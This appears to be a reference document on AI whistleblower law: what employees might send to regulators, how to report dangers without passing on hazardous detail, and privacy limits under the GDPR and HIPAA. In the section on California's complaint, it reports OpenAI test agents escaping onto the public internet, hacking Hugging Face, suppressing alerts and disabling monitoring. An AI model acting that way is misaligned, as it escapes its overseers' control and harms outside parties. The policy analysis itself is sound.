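
### One secure office or many recipients?

The Institute for Law & AI and AIWI both want stronger protection for whistleblowers. They would protect reports of dangers that break no law, cover outside testers and stop companies from using contracts to silence people. They differ mainly on how to treat confidential material.

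The Institute for Law & AI worries about theft, partly because a developer has less reason to invest in research if its breakthroughs will soon reach its competitors. It suggests a designated government office or hotline that can handle sensitive material securely. If companies remain worried about trade secrets, the law could protect reports of danger only when they go to that office. Legislators could then define the subject of a report broadly while keeping the number of recipients small.

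AIWI worries more about people who say nothing. Its guide to good legislation, *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), recommends immunity from civil and criminal liability for protected disclosures. The immunity would apply regardless of the whistleblower's motive, and even if someone else had already disclosed the information, a rule that would have helped Raphaël Halet in Luxembourg. Whistleblowers could report to attorneys general, regulators, the police and members of Congress, who should keep the material confidential and have enough technical expertise to assess it. The guide doesn't propose a trade secret exception or a limit on volume.

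A single secure office has advantages for the most dangerous material, because it could pay for proper storage and hire people who can read a test transcript, which a member of Congress can't easily do. But an office can also be slow or wrong. The tax official who mishandled Richard Boyle's complaint and the nuclear regulator that tolerated the practice at Millstone were both proper recipients. It would make more sense to limit who can receive the dangerous material than who can receive the report. A law could let an employee send a results table or an email to any of AIWI's recipients, but let her send weapon instructions or model weights, if anyone needs them at all, only to the secure office. Peiter Zatko did something similar when he sent his most sensitive evidence to only two of the bodies that received his complaint.

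AIWI's two July 2026 papers differ on whether the law should protect public disclosure, although AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, worked on both. Ganz and Koch advise against protecting it in the United States because doing so would be unprecedented. Gitau and colleagues would protect it if official channels had failed, if the danger was imminent and serious, or if the person reasonably believed that reporting would be futile or lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence. They exclude classified information but set no limit on other material. Their conditions resemble the EU's but omit its necessity test. That omission is hard to defend because a regulator can keep surplus material confidential, but nobody can take back a published method for making a pathogen.

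Ganz and Koch would also protect "duty speech", disclosures that people make as part of their normal work. This fits Tomek Korbak, who says that talking to METR was his job at OpenAI. But it might not have protected him, because neither Ganz and Koch's guide nor SB 53 lists an outside safety organisation as a recipient.

Neither organisation proposes a rule on copying. AIWI's immunity would apply "with respect to protected disclosures", and an American court could decide that those words do not cover gathering evidence, as the Australian court did in Boyle's case. A drafter could avoid this by adding that an employee may copy records she is already entitled to see if she reasonably believes they show the danger and gives the copies only to a protected recipient.

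## Which AI materials does a safety regulator need?

The AI laws in California, New York and the EU don't list the files that a safety report should contain. The material a regulator needs depends mainly on the accusation. To show that a company hid a test result, an official needs the published report and the result. But if the company denies that its model can help build a weapon, someone may eventually have to test the model.

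### California's complaint against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the public internet and broke into Hugging Face. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI endangered the public and misled people about its safeguards. He wants a court order making the company change its practices and, according to Smalley (2026) in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

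Much of the complaint's introduction relies on OpenAI's own public statements. Bonta contrasts the company's assurances that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight with its later account that it learned of the attack days afterwards, from Hugging Face. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta also cites two more recent OpenAI publications. In one, OpenAI disclosed that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. In the other, its researchers found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

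Another allegation relies on OpenAI's own count. According to the complaint, the company told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI also gave the office redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described some incidents in general terms. The introduction also quotes current and former employees, but only on the general risk of losing control of AI.

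The introduction quotes no internal messages and cites no technical logs, source code or model weights. Some of its claims, such as the claim that hundreds of agents took part in the attack, must originally have come from logs. But Bonta's lawyers may not have needed the raw records, because OpenAI had already published a technical report and commissioned an independent one. The introduction is only a summary, and it gives no source for two of the most damaging claims, that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs and that it broke its own internal policies. Internal messages would be the natural evidence for both.

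Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and the redacted messages, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI told Boone that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

A regulator can sue over a technical failure without citing logs, but it can't work out what went wrong from a count of 80 incidents. An employee could help by listing the incident numbers, the dates and the teams that investigated. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office could then demand the specific records without the employee having to hand over any logs.

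Other states started with even less material. On 4 August, fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all its materials about the intrusion (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). Their letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), links to news articles about the attack. Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena later that month (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). But these officials had the advantage that OpenAI and Hugging Face had both announced the incident. An employee who reports something no outsider knows about has to supply the kind of information these officials could get from news articles.

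### What EU regulators can obtain themselves

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has three powers over providers of general-purpose AI models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes them as designed to escalate, starting with requests for documents.

Under that first power, the Commission may request the technical documentation that the AI Act requires, or any other information it needs to assess whether the provider is complying, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page. The Commission must specify in the request what information it wants and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The power has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 91*.

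Pointers help the Commission specify what it wants. A developer asked for "all safety information" can decide what counts, but it would find it much harder to be selective if the Commission requested the results of every biological test run in March.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a model if the documents are not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Office can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an API, which lets outside software use the model, or through other technical means, including the source code.

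The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows this access to include the model weights, the computers that run the model and everything the developer's own employees can reach, if this is appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logging of what the testers do, where this is necessary to protect the evaluation. Experts must have proper security and keep what they see confidential.

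An employee in the EU would therefore struggle to show that she needed to send the weights, because the AI Office can get access to them from the developer and arrange security before its experts begin. The evaluation rules took effect only in August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how well they work. But even if the office proves slow, secretly sending it a copy of the weights to speed it up would be dangerous.

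A good tip may matter more when the danger is urgent. Under the Regulation, the Commission can order temporary measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage, and the Commission must make a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning that the evidence supports one at first sight. A results table could be much more useful for meeting these conditions than a verbal warning.

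The Regulation also gives a whistleblower a reason to let the developer supply its own documents. If the Commission notifies the developer of preliminary findings that could lead to a fine, the developer can ask to see the evidence. It receives every document mentioned in the findings, with confidential information redacted. A few outside lawyers and technical experts working for the developer can normally see the rest of the file unredacted, but they may not pass on its contents. Anyone who voluntarily supplied documents for the proceedings is taken to have agreed to this access. The Commission can withhold a document in exceptional cases, and the AI Office promises to protect a whistleblower's identity. But a document from a whistleblower can contain clues that nobody thought to remove, such as the name of the account that downloaded it, and the developer's own copy would not contain them.

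### What each allegation requires

The table below is this reference's own analysis, not official guidance. It covers a first report to a regulator that can demand records. The last column lists what an employee should normally leave out at that stage. An artifact is any record or product of AI development.

| Allegation | Facts to show | Least sensitive artifact | Pointers to the rest | Surplus in a first report |
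|---|---|---|---|---|
| False or incomplete safety report | What the developer published, what it knew by then and who knew it | The published report and one dated line of results | Test name, run number, date, people who received the result | Transcripts, code, user logs, weights |
| Skipped evaluation | The developer had promised or was required to run a test, and released the model without it | The promise, and a release checklist or message showing that the test had not run | Release date, responsible team, system that records test runs | Results of unrelated tests, evaluation code, weights |
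| Unreported incident | What happened, when the developer found out and why it had to report it | A dated incident summary | Incident number, investigators' names, where the logs are and when they expire | Raw logs, passwords, details that would help someone repeat the attack |
| Weak protection of model weights | Which safeguard is missing, who can reach the weights and what the developer claimed | A count of accounts with access, or the summary of a security review | Date of the review, person in charge of storage, earlier internal warnings | The weights, passwords, network maps, a working way in |
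| Dangerous capability that the developer denies | Which version of the model gave dangerous help, how often and with which safeguards | A results table with the number of attempts and the scoring rules | Model version, test settings, people who graded the answers, location of the transcripts | Dangerous answers, user logs, weights |

A false or incomplete report is usually the easiest to show, because half of the evidence is already public. Such disputes have already begun. In February 2026, a watchdog accused OpenAI of violating California's AI law, and the company denied it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026). Outsiders making this kind of accusation depend heavily on what the developer publishes, so an insider who knows of one unpublished result can add a great deal.

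A skipped evaluation is harder to show because no document proves that a test never happened, and an employee who searches every folder could still have missed the record of it. The regulator can instead ask the developer for a complete list of test runs. If the test isn't on the list, the developer has more or less confirmed the allegation. If the developer produces a result, either the employee was wrong or the regulator has something new to check.

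An employee disclosing an unreported incident needs to describe it well enough for an official to see that the law required the developer to report it. She doesn't have to prove that the developer failed to do so, since the regulator can check its own files. Her report could follow the short outline that California and New York set for developers' incident reports.

An employee who copies a model's weights to show that weak security lets anyone copy them commits the theft she is warning about. Peiter Zatko's complaint about Twitter is a better example, because he counted outdated servers and described who had access. Even a count can help an attacker, so it should go to a regulator, not the press.

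The last row of the table is the least certain, because a results table may not show whether a model is dangerous. The developer can accept the score and still argue that the test was too easy, or that the model's answers contained only information found in textbooks.

### Audits need more than tips

Researchers who study AI audits would find these lists far too short. An auditor with black-box access can only send a model questions and look at its answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares this to judging software without reading or changing its code. Auditors cannot try every possible question, so they can miss failures that appear only in unusual circumstances. With access to a model's internal workings, they can search for such failures more efficiently. They can also train the model a little further to check for dormant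 harmful abilities.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). They argue that deeper access, more information and more time would reduce false negatives, where a model's dangerous capability goes undetected. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box access because such access gives direct evidence of how a particular system behaves, but it treats this access as the minimum for an audit.

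If specialists with access to a model can miss a dangerous capability, a regulator with one page of results could miss it too. That seems a good reason for an employee to send more.

Auditors need deep access mostly because they have to look for problems that nobody has pointed out, and may have to say whether the developer's safety claims are true in general. Questioning a model isn't enough for that because, as Casper and colleagues note, it can show that a failure exists but can't show that there are none. A whistleblower doesn't have to do that broader search, since a tip points to one problem.

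When deep access is necessary, the developer can provide it without giving up control of the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest giving auditors an interface that runs their tests on the developer's servers, or letting them work in a secure room at its offices. Weights from an employee would also be weaker evidence than they appear. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors in all but the most basic audits to verify that the model they examine is the one the company actually uses. A regulator with a leaked copy would have to verify this too, probably with the developer's help.

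Tips can also reveal what audits miss. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors largely take the company's word and can't detect intentional concealment. At the next level, auditors spend months gathering direct evidence, at a cost of perhaps $1 million or more. They can catch a company that publishes only its favourable results, but they still assume that it isn't actively deceiving them. The researchers recommend protected whistleblowing channels as one safeguard against selective disclosure. An employee who says "there was another test, and it failed" gives auditors information that they might not find even with full access to the model, because the test was left out of the paperwork.

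The audit research shows that a company's bare assurance is not enough. Charnock and colleagues sort what developers can tell outside evaluators about internal tests into three grades. The lowest is a simple statement, such as OpenAI's assurance to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. The middle grade adds the method, the sample size and the uncertainty of the results, and the highest includes full reports and transcripts. If a developer is hiding a failed test, its simple statement may be false, so a regulator checking a tip should ask for at least the middle grade, which contains no dangerous answers. The researchers warn that full transcripts might reveal information about specific pathogens, and suggest redacting sensitive details that are not central to the result.

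### When deeper material might matter

A regulator's need for technical material is clearest when a model's capability is disputed. If the developer says that a failed test was faulty, an expert may need the evaluation code to look for the fault and the transcripts to judge whether the answers would have helped anyone. The regulator is then justified in demanding both, but an employee is justified in sending them only if the regulator has no realistic way to get them. Even then, the employee might not need to include the dangerous answers.

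Records about to disappear are a more common problem, because many computer systems delete old logs automatically. The obvious remedy is a demand like the one from the fifteen attorneys general, which a regulator can make before it has any internal documents. The employee can help by reporting which records are at risk and when they will expire. If she has a specific reason to think that someone will delete or alter a record before the regulator can act, she has a much better case for copying it. She should still choose the smallest record that would prove the point. The incident summary is often enough, even when the full logs run to millions of lines.

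The hardest case is a developer that doesn't cooperate. If Bonta's account of OpenAI's subpoena responses is right, it seriously weakens the advice that employees should send pointers and leave the rest to the authorities, because an official can name the exact file and still not receive it. Repeated refusals would make it more reasonable for an employee to send a results table or an incident summary herself. They would do much less to justify sending weights or weapon instructions, because a leak would be just as harmful however badly the developer behaved.

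### The evaluator's case in full

Suppose the evaluator in the invented example works in the EU and has sent the AI Office a short message about the missing biological test. The office uses Article 91 to request the results of every biological test run on the model over several months. The materials it needs next depend on the developer's answer.

If the developer handed over the results, including the failed test, the evaluator's own copy of the table would add nothing. The office would still want to know whether the omission was deliberate, so it would ask for the emails about the release. The evaluator could tell the office who wrote them and when.

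If the developer says that the test was faulty and that staff reran it, the office should ask for the record of the rerun. As she warned from the start, a clean result and a clear explanation of the fault might end the matter. Otherwise, the office could ask for the code and transcripts, or have experts evaluate the model under Article 92. It would probably go straight to that evaluation if the developer accepted the original result but denied that the model's help was dangerous.

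Her copy of the table would matter most if the developer denied that the test took place. The developer risks a fine for a false answer only if someone can prove it false, and without the table the office has just her word against the company's. The table gives the office a run number and a date, which it could use to look for traces of the run on the developer's systems.

Her seven items are ranked here by how strong the case is for sending them. The ranking and the table are this reference's own analysis.

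1. **Her recollection** should go in the first message. It identifies the test, the approximate date and the people who were there, and she doesn't have to copy anything.
2. **The dated results table** is the best document to send, because it proves the central fact and contains nothing that would help make a weapon. She should normally wait until the office asks for it, unless she has reason to fear that the developer will change or delete it.
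3. **The emails about the release decision** are better evidence than the table of what managers knew and intended. She should first describe them by date, sender and recipient, and keep back anything that may contain legal advice.
4. **The evaluation code** matters only if the developer disputes the test. She can tell the office what the program is called and where the developer keeps it.
5. **The full test transcripts** would probably persuade an expert more than the code would, but they rank lower because they may contain usable steps towards a weapon. A few redacted extracts would rank higher.
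6. **The user chat logs** show nothing about a test that took place before the release. They might be relevant to a different allegation, such as that members of the public were already getting dangerous help, but they would also expose people's private conversations.
7. **The model weights** should stay where they are. They don't show that anyone left a result out of a report, and the office can request access to them if it ever needs to run the model.

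In California, the evaluator would have more reason to send the table early. If her developer gave the Attorney General as little in response to a subpoena as he says OpenAI did, he might wait months for a single page of results. For the same reason, sending the emails would be somewhat easier to justify, except for any legal advice in them. The other five items would stay in the same order, since he could ask a court to enforce the subpoena if he needed the code or the transcripts.

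## Can a report prove a danger without passing on the dangerous details?

Hazardous detail is technical content that would help someone cause the harm a report warns about, such as a list of materials or the order of steps in a procedure. In the invented example, the full test transcripts are the most direct evidence that the model is dangerous, but they rank low among the things to send because they may contain usable steps towards a weapon.

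The *New York Times* faced this problem in April 2026, when it described more than a dozen chatbot conversations that scientists had shared with it. According to The Star's reprint, *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), one source was David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company had hired to test a chatbot before release. He asked the *Times* to withhold the pathogen's name and other specifics. The reporters showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity and published some of their opinions. Readers learned what kind of help the chatbots gave and what specialists thought of it, but could check very little of this themselves.

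### Software flaws and attack code

Someone who finds a security flaw in a program has a similar problem, because attackers could use a full explanation of the flaw to exploit it. The usual answer is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately and the public learns about it later, ideally once a fix exists. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes such reports between finders and software vendors, publishes *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*.

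A vendor first has to confirm that the flaw is real. Its engineers generally need the exact version of the product, its settings, the steps that trigger the flaw and what happens as a result. Many vendors also want a proof of concept, a small piece of code that triggers the flaw but needn't do any damage. A traditional one opens the computer's calculator, which is harmless but shows that an attacker could have run something worse.

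The public needs less technical detail than the vendor does. When people who find a vulnerability publish on their own after failing to reach the vendor, CERT/CC's *Request Guidelines* advises them to tell users enough to understand the problem and protect themselves, "but not a full proof-of-concept that can be misused".

AI whistleblowers can borrow the idea of giving different recipients different amounts of detail, but the comparison with software flaws is imperfect. The details of a software flaw matter much less once the vendor has repaired the program and users have updated it, whereas a method for making a pathogen stays dangerous. Biology also has no exact equivalent of the calculator, although a test can use a harmless organism that takes similar skills to handle. Vendors also sometimes dismiss reports. The *New York Times* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had at first dismissed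 several security flaws found by independent researchers, though OpenAI now says that it acts promptly. A whistleblower whose employer already knows about the danger needs a regulator to confirm it.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 an American advisory board tried to separate a biological danger from its details, and the attempt failed. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu might spread among people. Health officials badly wanted to know whether the virus could spread this way among mammals. But the papers the teams had sent to *Science* and *Nature* also described how to make the virus spread this way.

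US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice, and all 23 members voted to recommend redaction (Holtcamp 2012, *One Study, Two Paths*). The journals would publish the conclusions but omit the experimental data that would let someone repeat the work or make the viruses another way (NIH, *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication*). Scientists who needed the omitted details would get them separately. The board had no legal power over publication (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*), so the journals and the researchers had to decide. They agreed to the redactions, but *Science* wanted the government to write a plan for supplying the details to every responsible scientist who asked.

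At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The researchers revised their papers, and the board met again in March. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) backed full publication of Kawaoka's paper by a unanimous vote, and publication of the data and methods in Fouchier's, after some scientific clarifications, by twelve votes to six. The majority thought that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, that the details could help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and that withholding them could damage international cooperation. The six dissenters concluded that Fouchier's revised paper was "immediately and directly enabling".

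Board member Ken Berns gave Holtcamp a more practical explanation. He said there was no good international mechanism for getting the details to the people who needed them, and no agency was willing to take on the job. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

*Science* did not try such a mechanism until 2025. Researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere had found that AI tools could redesign toxins so that the screening software used by DNA suppliers missed them. They held back publication until most suppliers had a fix. *Science* rejected their first submission because it was too vague to reproduce, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025). The journal later accepted a version with tiered access, which Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes. A nonprofit holds the sensitive data and code, sorted by how hazardous they are.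 An expert committee checks who is asking and why, and approved researchers sign nondisclosure terms. Microsoft gave the nonprofit an endowment to keep the scheme running.

Redaction failed in the H5N1 dispute largely because nobody would manage the withheld details. The case therefore doesn't prove that redaction can't work. A whistleblower can't set up an endowed nonprofit to manage such details, so she depends on a regulator to do it.

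### What AI developers already publish

AI developers regularly publish alarming results without the hazardous details. Anthropic's May 2025 safety report on its Claude 4 models described a trial in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had ordinary internet resources, and another could also use Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The first group's plans scored 25% on average and the second group's 63%. Anthropic published the trial's design and scores but not the plans. It couldn't rule out that the model had reached a dangerous level, so it released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards.

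Those numbers are informative, but they don't show whether a plan that scored 63% would work. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, mentions this trial as one whose value may be limited if outsiders can't examine the method. It asks developers to state how many questions a test had, how the graders scored the answers and how often they agreed, which safeguards were on, how uncertain the results are and how well humans did. None of that requires printing a dangerous answer, though the standard also asks for one example question with its response. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, it recommends giving the detail to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and including that body's statement in the report.

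Developers also publish the thresholds they judge a model against. In September 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic had already called this second judgment much less clear for Mythos 5, released in June, than for earlier models. Outside reviewers such as MCNAIR, which assessed the Mythos 5.1 decision, had to work from the public evidence. A summary is enough when the result is far from the threshold, but when it is close, a reader may need to see the model's answers to know which side the model is on.

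### A report in five layers

A whistleblower can copy this approach. Suppose the evaluator's developer set a limit of 10 attempts out of 50 in which the model could give usable help, and the model gave it in 31. Her report to a regulator could have five layers, which she can disclose one at a time, stopping once the regulator has enough.

1. The claim comes first. She names the model version, the kind of test and the published statement that the result contradicts. This gives an official something to check, but at this point there is only her word for it.
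2. Next is the aggregate result: 31 out of 50 against a limit of 10, with the scoring rules and the safeguards in use. If the attempts were independent, the model's true rate is probably between about 48% and 74%, so chance can't explain a score so far above the 20% limit. The graders could still have been too generous, or the test too easy.
3. A redacted sample is one exchange without the names of materials, the quantities or the steps. It shows that the model answered instead of refusing, and how thorough the answer looked. It can't show that the missing parts were correct. The developer may also accuse her of picking the worst exchange, which is a good reason to use the first one in the run.
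4. Pointers to the full record include the run number, the location of the transcripts and the names of the graders. They prove nothing by themselves, but the regulator can use them to get the originals from the developer and compare them with her account. The originals may be gone by then.
5. Finally, she offers to help a cleared expert examine the rest. The regulator, not the evaluator, should decide who is cleared to see it, and the expert should preferably work on a secure system at the developer or the regulator. The expert can then say whether the answers were accurate and dangerous without repeating them. Everyone else has to trust the expert.

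She accuses the developer of leaving out a failed test, so she may need only the first two layers and the pointers. She doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous, because the developer set the limit itself. The sample and the expert matter more if the developer admits the score but denies that the model is dangerous.

The redacted sample is also the riskiest layer for her to make. If she copies the full transcript to her own laptop to redact it, she has taken the hazardous detail out of the developer's control before removing any of it. Drawing a black box over text may also leave the words in the file, where anyone can recover them. Retyping the harmless parts is safer, but the result is easier to dismiss as invented. Cryptographic methods may help with that. She would often do better to skip this layer and let the regulator ask the developer for a sample.

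### When the missing details are the dispute

Redaction can remove the evidence that would make a claim believable. In July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons, and that experts judged some of its answers "deadly accurate". Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, noted that the newspaper hadn't fully explained how OpenAI detected these requests, and that OpenAI said most of them concerned poisons. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, OpenAI rated GPT-5 high-risk in the summer of 2025 and lowered the rating that autumn, although employees kept finding problematic answers after release. Without seeing the answers, an outsider can't tell whether the lower rating was justified.

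Whoever redacts the report may also misjudge what is hazardous. Holtcamp describes a team that published a way of making a mouse virus deadlier. Neither the researchers nor the journal's editors had access to the classified information that would have helped them judge whether someone could misuse the technique on smallpox. An evaluator who knows more about software than biology could easily leave in a dangerous detail because it looks trivial to her. Even specialists disagree, as the twelve-to-six vote on Fouchier's paper shows. The evaluator should therefore remove too much rather than too little, because a leak can't be undone, while a regulator can still ask for a missing passage.

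A company can also dispute the summary. When the *Times* described its transcripts, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic replied that the chats lacked the detail someone would need to cause harm. Google said its own biologists had found the information publicly available and harmless. An Anthropic safety leader distinguished plausible-sounding text from what a person would need to act. But Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins, one of the seven experts, called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic", and another, Jens Kuhn, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine an attack. Both sides could be right, since an answer that is useless to a beginner may still help an expert.

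The scientists can't settle the argument in public without printing the details. An evaluator who reports to a regulator has a better option, because an expert can put the same questions to the same model and read the new answers in a secure room. This works only if that model still exists. Google told the *Times* that its newest models would no longer answer the more serious questions. That is good for safety, but a test of the new version would show nothing about the old one. The evaluator's first message should therefore give the exact version and ask the regulator to make the developer preserve it, along with the safeguards and settings used in the test.

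## What limits apply to users' personal data?

A leaked chat log can do serious harm even if it contains nothing useful to a weapon-maker. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts, affairs and legal troubles, and they often describe relatives or colleagues who have never used the product. An employee who copies an email between two managers exposes people who took part in the decision she is reporting, but copying the chats of a thousand users exposes at least a thousand people who had no part in it.

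Users can still be identified after their names are removed. In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with a number in place of each name. Within days the *New York Times* had identified one of them, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from her searches. A conversation usually reveals more than a search, because people explain their circumstances in full sentences. Even two facts together can identify someone, so the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Guidelines on processing personal information within a whistleblowing procedure* (2016) warn EU institutions not to keep a whistleblower's nationality alongside the type of case.

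### Whose duty is it in Europe?

Article 17 of the European Union's Whistleblower Directive applies the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, to personal data in whistleblower reports. It also forbids collecting personal data that are "manifestly not relevant for the handling of a specific report" and requires that any collected by accident be deleted promptly.

The article doesn't specify who must delete irrelevant personal data, but it most naturally means the recipient of the report. Regulators and companies' own reporting offices handle reports, and they can easily collect such data by accident when they open an attachment. Cotoia, a regulatory manager at an American law firm, also interprets the duty this way. The Directive requires penalties for people who knowingly report false information, but not for people who include irrelevant personal data.

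The necessity test in Article 21 limits what a whistleblower may send, and it also applies to claims for breaking data protection rules. It is harder to pass than the test in Article 17 for what a regulator may keep. A regulator may keep a chat that is only faintly relevant, but the employee who sent it could be liable if she had no good reason to think anyone needed it.

The GDPR has its own principle of data minimisation, which limits personal data to what is adequate, relevant and necessary for the purpose. This duty falls on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to use the data. The developer is normally the controller of its users' chats, and a regulator becomes one for the chats it receives. An employee who downloads chats for her own report has probably become a controller too, because she is using them for a purpose her employer did not set. The GDPR exempts purely personal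 or household activity, but building a case against a company is unlikely to qualify.

In an example from the EDPS guidelines, a whistleblower attaches a hotel's list of 200 guests to prove that one man was there on a certain date. The other 199 have no link to the case, so the institution should do nothing further with their details. The guidelines make this the institution's responsibility and don't criticise the whistleblower, although a copy of one line might have proved the same thing. They do recommend that institutions tell staff to leave out irrelevant information about sensitive subjects such as health, sex life, religion and political opinions.

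The guidelines, which the EDPS updated in 2019, mainly concern reports from the EU institutions' own staff. But the EDPS also supervises the AI Office when an employee of an AI company writes to it, because the office is part of the European Commission, an EU institution.

People normally have a right to know that an authority is using their data, so if someone sends in a folder of chats, the authority could have to write thousands of letters. The EDPS accepts that informing everyone may take disproportionate effort, and that contacting people can intrude more than the original processing did. For example, a letter telling a woman that officials have her conversation about an abortion might intrude more than their processing of it.

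Deletion also comes too late to keep the chats entirely private. If a report reaches the wrong official, Article 12 of the Directive requires him to forward it "without modification" to the staff who handle reports, so he can't remove the irrelevant chats first. A newspaper has no duty under Article 17, which covers only reports made inside an organisation or to an authority. The GDPR also lets countries exempt journalism from many of its rules.

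### Does HIPAA's minimum-necessary rule bind a whistleblower?

The phrase "minimum necessary" comes from HIPAA, the American Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act. The US health department's privacy rule (HHS, 2017) requires "a covered entity or business associate" to make reasonable efforts to limit patient information to the minimum necessary for the purpose. Covered entities include hospitals, most doctors and health insurers. A business associate handles patient data for a covered entity, as a billing company or an AI vendor might.

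Section 164.502(j) of the rule deals with whistleblowers. A hospital does not break the privacy rule when a member of its workforce discloses patient information, provided that:

1. she believes in good faith that the hospital has acted unlawfully, broken professional or clinical standards, or potentially endangered patients, workers or the public;
2. she gives the information to an agency with authority to oversee the conduct, an appropriate accreditation body, or a lawyer she has hired to advise on her legal options.

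Neither condition limits how much a whistleblower may disclose. The rule's next paragraph, on workers who are victims of a crime, restricts what they may tell the police about the suspect to a short list of details, so the department evidently could have written a limit for whistleblowers if it had wanted one. Some commenters had asked it to hold whistleblowers to the minimum-necessary requirement. When it issued the rule in 2000, the department replied that the standard "applies to covered entities, not to whistleblowers". The reply appears in Bricker's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, a law firm's reprint of the rule and the department's explanations.

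A nurse who sends a patient's whole file to the state health department is not breaking the minimum-necessary rule, even if one page would have been enough. But this gives her limited protection, because section 164.502(j) protects the hospital rather than the nurse. The U.S. Department of Health and Human Services explained that it had no power to regulate hospital staff directly. It exempted whistleblowers from the sanctions that hospitals must impose for improper disclosures, and said that hospitals may not use the privacy rule to punish them. But it left open what a hospital may do under other laws. HIPAA's criminal provision can also apply to an individual who knowingly obtains or discloses patient records without authorization.

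The position is less clear for people who work with an AI vendor. The department's statement in 2000 mentioned only covered entities. The minimum-necessary rule now binds business associates too, but the whistleblower provision still excuses only the covered entity. Read literally, the provision protects the hospital if a vendor's employee sends patient transcripts to a health regulator, but it may not protect the vendor. A self-employed consultant who counts as a business associate could have to meet the minimum-necessary limit herself.

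The department removed law enforcement officials from an earlier draft of the list of permitted recipients, although Bloomberg BNA (2014) describes an Ohio federal ruling that treated the Justice Department as a health oversight agency. An office that supervises AI developers might not qualify unless it also has authority over the hospital's conduct.

Several health care associations argued that whistleblowers could report violations without identifying patients. Bricker records that HHS disagreed for some cases, especially those about patient care and billing. Investigators have to explain why they want particular records, and a court may reject a subpoena that lacks this explanation. Demanding thousands of files to find a few fraudulent ones is also too expensive. These reasons support sending identifiers more strongly than they support sending whole records. An employee reporting a problem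 with a chatbot could provide a conversation number, which could let an official demand the right chat without the employee copying any of it. According to HHS, a hospital that receives an official's request for records may generally rely on the official's statement that it asks for only the minimum necessary, as long as that reliance is reasonable.

HIPAA doesn't cover most chatbot conversations, even medical ones, because the companies that run general-purpose chatbots are usually neither covered entities nor working for one. If a patient described her symptoms to her hospital's own assistant, HIPAA would probably apply.

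### Employees who took personal records

Aldrich worked for the chief executive of Rural Health Services Consortium, an American medical provider. After the company fired its chief financial officer, Benny Brewster, he sued for age discrimination. The chief executive then sent Aldrich an email, telling her to delete it and warning that Brewster's lawyers might read it. Aldrich believed her boss was destroying evidence, so she forwarded all the emails between them to her personal Yahoo account. Many contained confidential patient information. The company fired her after she refused to erase the emails.

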